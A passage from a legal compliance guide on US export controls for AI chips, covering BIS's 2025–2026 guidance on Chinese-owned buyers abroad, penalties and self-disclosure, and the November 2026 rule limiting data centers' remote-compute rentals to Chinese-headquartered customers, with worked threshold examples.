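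BIS said in the Federal Register that its January policy maintained the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. It would have had no reason to say so if those companies could receive the chips without a license. A seller could object that a review policy explains how BIS judges license applications, not when it requires a license. But some lawyers, including Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, were by then treating the headquarters test as still in force.

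A seller also needs evidence that it relied on the press release, such as a compliance memo or legal advice from mid-2025. A seller that never looked at the rules will not have this evidence. Reliance helps little with ".b" chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule had not moved their headquarters test. It does not help a seller that hid the buyer's parent company or knew the chips would go on to China.

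Criminal charges seem unlikely for a sale made openly in the summer of 2025 if the file identifies the Chinese parent and contains a memo explaining why the seller thought it could ship. In a civil case, the same evidence is more likely to reduce the penalty than to defeat the claim.

### Which sales to review

The company should start the review by suspending the deletion of records and pausing shipments to customers whose ownership is in doubt. Outside counsel should normally direct the work, so that legal privilege protects the company's analysis of its own conduct.

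The seller should pull every shipment that meets these conditions:

- It contained an advanced computing item. That includes servers, so a search for the chips' own ECCN would miss many of the relevant sales.
- It went to, or moved within, any country outside the United States. Loans, demonstration units and warranty replacements count as well as sales.
- It left after 12 May 2025. The search should run up to the present, because a company that misread the policy in 2025 may have gone on misreading it after the guidance.

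Sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam should be reviewed even if the buyer had no Chinese parent. BIS had required a license for those destinations since 2023, so its argument that older requirements remained in force applies to them too. Yet Baker McKenzie summarizes the non-enforcement policy as covering buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent everywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. BIS did not directly address in the guidance whether the policy covers sales to these three countries.

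For each shipment, the seller should establish who owned the buyer on the day the chips shipped, whom they were for, and whether a license or license exception covered them. Current ownership records may be misleading if the buyer has since changed hands. The seller should also ask for current serial numbers and locations, because a sale to an honest Chinese-owned operator is a much smaller problem than a sale whose servers can no longer be found.

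It can then rank what it finds:

| Priority | What the file shows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips are missing or went to China, a military user or an Entity List company, or staff concealed the parent | Reliance is no defense, and there may be criminal liability |
| 2 | A Chinese parent, with ".b" chips at any date or ".a" chips since 15 January 2026 | The reliance argument is weak |
| 3 | A Chinese parent, with ".a" chips before 15 January 2026 | The reliance argument is reasonable |
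| 4 | No clear ultimate parent | The sale could belong in any other row |
| 5 | A proper check at the time, and a Chinese parent discovered later | Liability depends on whether BIS must prove knowledge |

Within each row, the largest sales should come first, since the maximum penalty rises with the value of the goods. Work on the fourth row should start before the other rows are finished, because a quick registry search will move many of its sales to a higher row or out of the review.

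### Penalties and the limitation period

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or $374,474, the amount set by the January 2025 inflation adjustment, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the value is nearly always higher. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which could put a chip dealer out of business faster than a fine would.

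Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting point for a civil settlement depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. Willful or reckless conduct, management involvement and harm to national security make a case more likely to count as egregious.

Suppose a dealer sent 40 servers to the company in Johor in four shipments, each worth $3 million. The most BIS could impose is $24 million, and the starting points would be:

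| | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $6 million | Up to $12 million |
| Egregious | Up to $12 million | Up to $24 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as the company's compliance program, cooperation and record. It has shown that it will seek the maximum penalty. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea.

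Pillsbury says the limitation period is five years. BIS therefore has until July 2030 to bring a case over a shipment made in July 2025, and another administration will be in office by then. A dealer can't be sure that the new administration will read the 2025 press release as generously as the officials who wrote it.

### Voluntary self-disclosure

Under Section 764.5, a company that has found a significant violation sends BIS's Office of Export Enforcement a short initial notification and then has 180 days to submit a full account with supporting documents. It can use an abbreviated report for minor or technical violations, such as a clerical error in a filing, but an unlicensed shipment of AI servers to a Chinese-owned buyer is unlikely to count as minor. BIS recommends that the company's review go back five years from the initial notification, so a dealer that starts with its 2025 sales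 may end up examining all its sales since the headquarters test began.

The main benefit of disclosing a violation to BIS is a lower starting point for the penalty. A company gets this benefit only if BIS receives the disclosure before a US agency has learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. Anyone exporting from the United States files shipment data electronically, so BIS can check the consignees against ownership records itself. BIS has less data on sales from Taiwan to Malaysia, but a distributor, a former employee or the data center may report those sales before the company does.

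Disclosure has drawbacks. The company gives BIS evidence of its own conduct and invites questions about other sales, and BIS may refer the matter to the Justice Department. Prosecutors there run a separate disclosure program and don't give credit for telling BIS, so a company that finds signs of willful conduct has to consider reporting to both. It may also have to tell lenders, insurers and suppliers.

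Staying silent is also risky, because the 2024 guidelines treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor. A company that investigates, finds a problem and does not disclose it could be worse off than if it had never investigated, though never investigating has obvious dangers too.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies that find potentially problematic sales to consider disclosing them. A seller would usually need a good reason not to disclose a sale in the first two rows of the ranking, and it should send the initial notification without waiting for the full review. Whether to disclose an open sale from the summer of 2025 is less clear. The seller can disclose it as a *possible* violation and still argue that it relied on the press release, which preserves its credit for disclosing without conceding the legal question. If it decides not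 to disclose, counsel should record why the company believes it committed no violation.

### Two criminal cases

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network in Texas. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner Alan Hao Hsu had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said Hsu, his company and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The government charged two other men and seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

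In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for customers in China. According to prosecutors, the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones were gone. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

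Prosecutors built both cases on deception and on chips allegedly bound for China itself, where no one doubted that a license was necessary. Neither case is much like that of a dealer who sold openly to a Chinese-owned data center because it misread the press release. Still, the dummy servers show why a company reviewing its sales should check serial numbers against its own shipping records, since a photograph of full racks proves very little.

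### General Prohibition Ten

A violation can also affect people who had no part in the original sale. Under General Prohibition Ten, in § 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, a person who knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item may not buy, sell, use, store, finance, move, dispose of or service it. No license exception overrides the prohibition.

For a data center in Johor with unlicensed H200 servers, the list covers almost every activity the business depends on. The operator uses the servers, the landlord stores them, a bank may have financed them and a contractor repairs them. Each risks liability once it has knowledge of the violation. The prohibition has no time limit of its own. In 2031, BIS may be too late to penalize the original sale, but using the servers that year with knowledge of the violation would be a new breach.

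The May 2026 guidance made this problem much more urgent, because Chinese-owned operators could no longer assume their chips had arrived lawfully. Without relief, they might have had to switch off their servers.

### What operators may continue to do

BIS said that bona fide data-center operators need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the items "because of this guidance". Hogan Lovells takes this to suggest that those activities would not violate General Prohibition Ten. However, BIS didn't mention the prohibition, grant a license or say that the chips had become lawful. Read narrowly, the sentence means only that the guidance itself does not require anyone to stop. Even so, BIS would find it hard to penalize an operator for these activities while the relief lasts. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS gave no timeline for further guidance.

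BIS did not define "bona fide," but having a Chinese parent can't be enough to disqualify an operator, because the operators that most obviously need the relief are Chinese-owned. The phrase more likely excludes shell companies, businesses that pass chips on to others, and buyers that lied about their ownership to get chips. An operator can support its claim with a lease, power bills, customer contracts, purchase records and an inventory whose serial numbers match its invoices.

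It is unclear whether the relief extends to anyone else. Baker McKenzie thinks the phrase could cover several kinds of data-center company, which might include a landlord that runs the building but doesn't own the servers. A bank is harder to include because it operates nothing and BIS did not list financing. The dealer that made the unlicensed sale should get advice before sending engineers to maintain the servers, since BIS addressed the sentence to operators and the dealer may know more than anyone about the violation.

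The four permitted activities leave several ordinary decisions unclear:

| What the operator wants to do | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Move a rack within the same building | Probably part of using or servicing it |
| Move servers to another site in the same country | Uncertain, because General Prohibition Ten lists transporting separately from using |
| Move servers to another country | A reexport, which needs its own license if the operator meets the headquarters test |
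| Replace a fan or power supply | Probably servicing, if the part itself needs no license |
| Replace a failed H200 | The new chip needs a license, and the exception for replacement parts requires a lawful original export |
| Sell used servers | Risky, because the prohibition lists selling separately from disposing |
| Scrap broken servers | Probably disposal, with records of their destruction |
| Add more servers | Not covered |

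Anyone who buys the equipment in a resale would be acquiring goods with a known violation attached, and BIS gave buyers no relief. Since November 2026, a sale within Malaysia has also needed its own license unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for American companies. Resale is still the most tempting item on the list, because businesses often use "disposal" to include selling old equipment.

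Taking on new customers can change an operator's obligations even if the chips stay where they are. Baker McKenzie advises operators to reassess their obligations whenever they add clients or capacity or otherwise change their services. It cites BIS's May 2025 policy statement on training AI models, in which BIS warned that a license may be required when someone knows that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, including China.

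An operator that wants firmer assurance can notify BIS that a violation has occurred and request permission to deal with the chips under § 764.5(f). Anyone may do this, even if someone else committed the violation. Because the request tells BIS about the chips, it makes most sense when the relief plainly doesn't cover what the operator needs to do, such as moving the whole site. Since 2024, BIS has also allowed people to return unlawfully exported items to the United States without asking first.

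### Earlier deployments under the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule reopened the question for data centers that had rented computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of these earlier deployments. The firm advises data-center operators to assess their enforcement risk and consider raising their concerns with BIS.

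Operators have good grounds to contest any claim that renting out remote access to computing power was itself unlawful. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 opinion that the EAR did not cover such services. The restrictions on military and weapons uses were separate.

The original shipment of the chips is more open to dispute. Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator bought servers in 2025 to fill a contract with a cloud customer from Shanghai. BIS could argue that the servers were "for" the Shanghai company, so the headquarters test required a license from the start. The operator would answer that it bought, kept and ran the servers itself and sold only a service. It could add that BIS would hardly have needed a new control on such data centers if the headquarters test already covered them. If BIS's argument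 succeeded, General Prohibition Ten could apply to many servers whose owners have no Chinese parent.

The rule does not appear to end the relief for operators. BIS doesn't announce a withdrawal in its summary, and Morrison Foerster doesn't list one among the main changes. Repealing the worldwide license requirement doesn't make the relief unnecessary, because the repeal doesn't retroactively legalize chips that arrived unlawfully in 2025.

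However, some operators can no longer rely on the relief alone. Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies must get a license to continue by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which 95 servers with eight H200s each would exceed.

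The May guidance may still let an operator above that threshold keep its servers installed and maintained, but the operator would need a license to keep serving those customers after the deadline. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so operators can ask it to clarify whether the relief continues and whom it covers.

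## Renting computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers

The May 2026 guidance covered chips supplied to companies that meet the headquarters test, but not those companies' use of someone else's chips over the internet. A Malaysian-owned operator could buy AI servers, install them in Johor and rent them all to a company in Shanghai, because BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export.

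BIS ended much of that freedom on 19 November 2026. Under the new § 744.24 of the EAR, suppliers need a license to send chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers. A data center that already has its chips needs a license before it starts providing that much to those customers. The same requirement applies to customers from Macau and the rest of Group D:5.

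### Why renting was not an export

When a company in Shanghai rents servers in Johor, its data and the results cross the border but the servers do not, unlike the goods in an ordinary export. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also held that a company did not export a program by letting foreigners run it on a US server, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

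The 2009 opinion came long before anyone trained large AI models on rented chips. By 2023, companies could use it to get around the headquarters test. A company that needed a license to own servers in Johor could instead rent identical ones from a local operator.

Congress has tried to close this route. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, filling what many people saw as a gap in the agency's existing powers.

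Without waiting for the bill, BIS issued § 744.24, which controls the chips and their end use but not the rental service itself. Renting out computing power below the threshold therefore remains outside the EAR. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. That is roughly the rule's effect on large customers, but an operator who took the description literally would apply for licenses it does not need.

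### When § 744.24 requires a license

The control covers 3A090 chips in both the ".a" and ".b" tiers, 4A090 computers, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory. The control applies to data centers in any foreign country, so a supplier may need a license under § 744.24 to ship to Frankfurt even though Germany is not a restricted destination.

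Delivering chips from Texas to a data center in Ohio is not an export. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

American operators abroad are not exempt, so an American cloud company that rents enough servers in Malaysia to a Shanghai company needs a license. The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers lifts only the separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that exclusion depends on monthly reports.

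#### Knowledge

A supplier needs a license under § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold. Suppose a dealer checks that an Osaka operator's tenants are all Japanese, then ships it servers. If the operator signs a Shanghai tenant six months later, the dealer has not broken the rule.

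That protection does not cover a dealer who avoids finding out. If the operator's loan prospectus names a Chinese company as its main tenant, a dealer who never read it will have trouble claiming not to have known.

#### Direct or indirect access

The control covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. An operator that rents servers to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them on to a company in Hangzhou, provides indirect access. The word "for" appears to cover a Singaporean contractor that trains a model on a Hangzhou client's behalf, even if the client never logs in.

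The rules are less clear when a Chinese company buys a finished AI service. If an American developer runs its own model on servers in Johor and sells the outputs to a company in Beijing, the buyer does not control the servers or choose what they run, but its requests still use computing power. BIS has said it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, so an operator should not assume that such services are exempt.

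#### Changes of use after delivery

BIS can also regulate chips already installed, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. If a data center starts serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold, the party making the change needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

| Situation | Who needs a license, and when |
|---|---|
| A dealer knows that the buyer will serve Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold | The dealer, before shipping |
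| A data center goes above the threshold after 19 November 2026 | Its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer, before the change |
| A data center was already above the threshold before that date | The data center, by 17 February 2027 if it wants to continue |

Several companies may share one site. For example, a landlord may provide the building and power while a cloud company owns the servers and rents them out. The cloud company decides who uses the chips, so it is the natural license applicant, but the landlord should get that in writing.

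#### No de minimis exemption

Controlled US parts can usually account for up to 25 percent of a foreign-made product's value, or 10 percent for a few destinations, without making the product subject to the EAR. Under § 744.24, a reexporter who knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on this *de minimis* rule for covered US-origin items built into a foreign product.

AI chips usually account for most of a server's price, so the exemption would rarely have helped a server dealer. It might have mattered for a prefabricated data hall, where the building, cooling and power equipment make up more of the value.

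#### Case-by-case review

BIS says it will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, but its preamble does not list the factors it will weigh. A Malaysian-owned operator with a Chinese tenant should have a better chance than a Chinese-owned one, which probably still faces the presumption of denial.

### The threshold in chips and racks

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance. Dividing the threshold by one chip's TPP gives the number of chips that fit under it:

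| | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | 757.96 | 333.33 |
| Most chips that stay within the threshold | 757 | 333 |
| Eight-chip servers needed to exceed it | 95 (760 chips, 12,032,320 TPP) | 42 (336 chips, 12,096,000 TPP) |
| Racks, at four servers to a rack | 24 | 11 |

Denser equipment reaches the threshold in even less space. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack of 72 chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000, or 2.88 million in total. Five racks exceed the threshold.

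This is a small installation for a commercial data center. At about 10 kilowatts each, 95 H200 servers draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling. A site with 100 megawatts for its servers would reach the threshold by renting about 1 percent of its capacity to Chinese-headquartered companies.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears not to depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 100 H200 servers for a weekend has access to as much TPP as one that rents them all year. If two Chinese tenants take turns on the same 50 servers, the TPP of those servers also seems to count only once.

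Operators have to decide whether to count each customer separately. BIS's preamble refers to a significant volume provided to "an entity" in one sentence and to "companies" in the next. If each customer had its own allowance, an operator could serve ten Chinese-headquartered customers with 90 H200 servers each. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a data center, which suggests one total for all such customers there. An operator should add its Chinese-headquartered customers together unless BIS says otherwise.

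Shared systems raise a similar problem because many cloud companies run a pool of servers and let software assign each job to whichever machines are free. A tenant that normally uses 40 servers but can reach 400 arguably has access to 400. A technical limit on how many servers the tenant can reach makes the figure of 40 much easier to defend.

#### Linked data centers

The threshold applies across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under it by dividing a tenant's servers between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so sites in Johor and Osaka could count as one.

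An ordinary internet connection presumably does not count as a link between two sites, because nearly every data center in the world would then be linked to every other. The relevant evidence is whether one system assigns jobs to both sites and keeps the same data at both. The operator should record how each pair of sites exchanges work before deciding that they have separate allowances.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

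BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. It says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. They are a large part of Chinese internet companies' business abroad, so the exemption may determine whether an operator needs a license.

The exclusion depends on how a tenant uses the servers, so the tenant's line of business is not enough to determine whether it applies. A shopping app's customer-service chatbot, for instance, is not obviously a recommender system. A tenant can also rank videos and train a language model on the same servers on the same day, and modern recommenders use some of the same techniques as language models.

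An operator that relies on the exclusion should put the recommender work on separate servers, get a written description of each workload, and compare it with the definition in the regulation. It should also keep usage records that would reveal a long training run. If the tenant mixes its workloads, the safe course is to count every server the tenant can reach.

### Existing services and the February deadline

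A data center that was above the threshold before the rule came out must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue the service.

The operator has to obtain the license by then, and applying may not be enough, because BIS does not say in its preamble that a pending application extends the deadline. The government's target for deciding an application is also 90 days, so an operator that files on 7 December could wait until 7 March, almost three weeks after the deadline. An operator therefore needs a plan for reducing the service on 17 February if it has not received an answer.

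The 90-day grace period covers only existing services. An operator that orders another 50 servers for the same Shanghai tenant needs a license before they ship. An operator that was below the threshold on 19 November gets no grace period if it exceeds the threshold in January.

BIS warns that operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", but does not define the phrase. BIS seems to be threatening to cut off their supplies rather than fine them for continuing to serve their Chinese tenants. This is probably because they began serving those tenants before § 744.24 existed, so BIS may have no new transfer to penalize.

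BIS can carry out the threat by notifying suppliers that any shipment to a named operator needs a license, or by putting the operator on the Entity List. Either step would leave the existing servers running for a while, but the operator could not easily replace failed chips or buy the next generation. The May 2026 relief for installed chips would not help, because it does not cover new purchases.

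### Licensing, capping or ending the service

An operator above the threshold can apply for a license, reduce its Chinese-headquartered customers' access, or end their contracts. It can also combine these options, for example by capping access now and applying for a license to expand it.

A license suits an operator that depends on Chinese tenants and can show how they use the chips. It is the only option that keeps a large contract intact. But BIS may refuse or attach conditions, and the operator has to reveal its customers to the US government. Some tenants will object, and Chinese data laws may restrict what they can hand over. The operator should ask for its tenants' cooperation before applying.

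An operator can cap access without permission from BIS, and the cap can take effect within days. This works best when the operator is only slightly above the threshold or has other customers waiting for the capacity. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. The operator could give those customers their own servers, job scheduler and storage, with no network connection to other machines.

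Separation within a single data center does not create a new allowance, but cutting the links between two sites might give each site its own. The operator would need to actually run the sites separately, because the EAR also prohibit acting with intent to evade a license requirement.

Ending the contracts removes the problem but is usually the most expensive choice. The operator may owe its tenants compensation and still have to repay the loans it used to buy the chips. Selling the chips is also difficult because most sales within Malaysia now need their own license. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out certain foreign restrictions against them. An operator with assets in China should get advice on Chinese law before sending termination notices.

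### Customer checks and contract terms

Operators have to trace each tenant's headquarters and ultimate parent, as chip sellers do, and then find out who uses the computing power. A Singaporean tenant with no Chinese parent may be renting for someone else. Warning signs include payment from an unrelated company in Shenzhen and a small start-up suddenly renting 100 servers.

The customer screening that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for H200 licenses is a useful model for an application under § 744.24. But the H200 policy's list of remote users is too short for this purpose because it omits some Group D:5 countries, such as Myanmar and Iraq.

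Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud companies to expect stricter customer verification and to document individual transactions. His advice concerned the bill, but operators already need the same records. For each tenant, an operator should log how many chips of each model the tenant could access and on which dates. It can do this without reading the tenant's data.

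The contract should:

- Set a maximum number of chips, which the operator's software enforces automatically.
- Require the tenant to disclose its ultimate parent and anyone else who will use the chips, and to give notice before either changes.
- Prohibit onward rental without consent, and make resellers impose the same terms on their own customers.
- Let the operator give BIS the tenant's details in a license application.
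- Let the operator suspend or reduce the service without paying damages if BIS refuses a license or the tenant's answers prove false.

Chip sellers will also want a signed statement from the operator giving the share of its capacity that Chinese-headquartered companies use now and the share it expects them to use later. If the operator refuses, the seller has a reason not to ship. An operator that already logs this use can answer quickly.

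### One operator with three tenants

In this invented example, Tebrau Compute is a Malaysian-owned operator with one data center in Johor. It has rented out 260 H200 servers since early 2026.

| Tenant | Servers rented | Servers used by Chinese-headquartered companies | TPP counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese game studio | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou retailer | 60 | 60 | 7,599,360 |
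| Singaporean-owned reseller | 80 | 40 | 5,066,240 |
| Total | 260 | 100 | 12,665,600 |

The retailer and the reseller exceed 12,000,000 only when combined, so on the cautious reading Tebrau needs a license by 17 February. Tebrau would have missed this if it had checked only its direct tenants' owners, because the reseller has no Chinese parent.

The count depends on the reseller being honest about who its customers are. If the reseller refuses to name them, Tebrau should assume that Chinese-headquartered companies use all 80 of the reseller's servers, which would bring the total to 140 servers, or 17,731,840 TPP.

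Tebrau is six servers over the limit. It could tell the reseller to reduce its Chinese customers from 40 servers to 34, which would bring the total to 94 servers and 11,905,664 TPP. Alternatively, the retailer might show that 15 of its servers only suggest products to shoppers. If those servers qualify as a recommender system and do not count, no customer has to give up servers, and the total falls to 85 servers, or 10,765,760 TPP.

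Suppose Tebrau has a second site in Batam, Indonesia, where the retailer rents 20 more servers, and one scheduler moves jobs between the sites. The two sites would probably count as linked, which would add the 20 servers to the Johor total. Tebrau could run the sites separately, but then the retailer could no longer use all its servers for one job.

The reseller's cap is the quickest solution. Tebrau loses the rent on at most six servers, and it can apply for a license if the retailer wants to expand. Without the license, renting even one more server to either group of Chinese customers would put Tebrau back over the threshold.

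### Reasons, objections and reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says Chinese-headquartered companies could use large amounts of rented computing power to build AI models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

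According to that press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Answers to practical questions could be slower because the officials who run the licensing system did not choose the wording.

#### Is the threshold in the right place?

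Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method for adding up computing power among the key issues for industry comments. Operators can fairly argue that 1 megawatt is too low for a control aimed at advanced AI, because it covers mid-sized customers doing ordinary commercial work.

A Chinese company could still train a model comparable to DeepSeek's V3 without any operator needing a license. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that this December 2024 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. On 757 chips, that would take roughly 3,700 hours, or five months. The leading models of late 2026 take far more computing power. Raising the threshold tenfold would spare many operators but shorten the same training run to about two weeks.

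#### Can BIS enforce it?

The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026, before the rule, that the viability of cloud controls would depend partly on their scope and on how technically robust their enforcement was. BIS cannot directly observe who uses a server in Johor, so it depends on operators' records and on their fear of losing access to new chips.

A Chinese company could also rent 90 servers from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it works well for running a finished model, because each request is independent. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. If they do, the work they most want to do abroad will also be the easiest to split among operators to avoid the threshold.

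Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis believe that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. Their evidence includes a large mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade figures, but those figures also cover ordinary servers, so the exact amount is uncertain. A control on foreign data centers doesn't cover smuggled chips, and it might even add to their supply if operators who lose Chinese tenants sell their servers to careless buyers.

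#### The burden on operators

Some disruption began before any deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. The grace period for goods in transit, which AIAIAI.FYI says ends on 21 December, does not cover servers still at the factory.

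AIAIAI.FYI also cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that customers and suppliers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Some of that business may only be delayed, and the new license requirement for Southeast Asia may account for part of the total. Investors reacted within a day. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35 percent on 17 November.

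A week before the rule, SemiAnalysis supported some restrictions on China but warned that badly designed ones would damage US interests (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*).

#### Host governments and China

Malaysia has told its data centers to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and analysts expect tighter scrutiny to slow the industry's growth. Singapore was reviewing the rule on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

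BIS says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the US export-control system. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator in Johor could therefore face pressure from both the US and China over the same contract.

#### Commenting on the rule

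BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 under docket number BIS-2026-0628. The most useful questions to raise would be whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined, how to count shared servers, and whether a service can continue while BIS decides on an application filed before 17 February. BIS publishes comments online, so operators should mark confidential customer information as the agency instructs.

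The rule applies while BIS considers the comments, and the deadline for existing services falls only 29 days after the comment period ends. On 5 December, AIAIAI.FYI still listed that deadline as 17 February. An operator above the threshold should plan for the current text rather than wait for an amendment.

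## What Chinese groups with foreign subsidiaries can still do

A Chinese group with a subsidiary in Johor, Dubai or Frankfurt has had two main ways to use advanced AI chips outside China. The subsidiary could buy them, or rent them from a local operator. The May 2026 guidance left little doubt that buying requires a license, which BIS will probably refuse. The November 2026 rule set a low limit on renting without a license. The group has other lawful options, but most mean fewer chips, weaker chips or a long wait.

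### What the groups had bought and rented

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese groups bought through foreign subsidiaries before May 2026. The usual estimate is "hundreds of thousands", which Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) attributes to one source quoted by the South China Morning Post. It isn't clear whether the source was counting chips or servers, which usually hold eight chips each, because the article's headline refers to chips and its text refers to servers.

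At the H200's power consumption, 100,000 chips would need about 125 megawatts before cooling, while 100,000 servers would need about 1,000 megawatts. The figure is easier to believe if it means 100,000 chips, but it is still one anonymous person's guess.

The same article suggests that these purchases could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025. They may explain some of it, but American cloud companies and Malaysian operators were also buying chips for use there.

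Spending plans give a rough sense of scale. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, cites one source who said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. At $300,000 a server, that would buy about 14,000 servers containing 112,000 chips. Several groups spending that much could buy hundreds of thousands of chips, though a 2027 budget doesn't show what they had already bought.

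More is known about rentals. Between November 2025 and March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on arrangements involving ByteDance and the Shanghai company INF Tech, and the Financial Times reported on one involving Tencent. The last two columns use the B200's TPP of 36,000 for every chip:

| Customer | Location and operator | Chips reported | Total TPP | Multiple of the § 744.24 threshold |
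|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indosat | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | Osaka, Datasection | Up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | About 36,000, planned | 1,296 million | 108 |

These contracts were private, so the numbers come from what people told reporters. Even if the numbers are overstated by half, each arrangement would still be well above the new threshold.

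Alibaba's use is harder to measure. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL, but gives no number. Public reporting has mostly covered Southeast Asia and Japan, with little on the Gulf or Europe.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). This forecast predates the November rule, so it is better evidence of how much computing power the groups stood to lose than of how much they had.

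### Whether the May guidance changed anything

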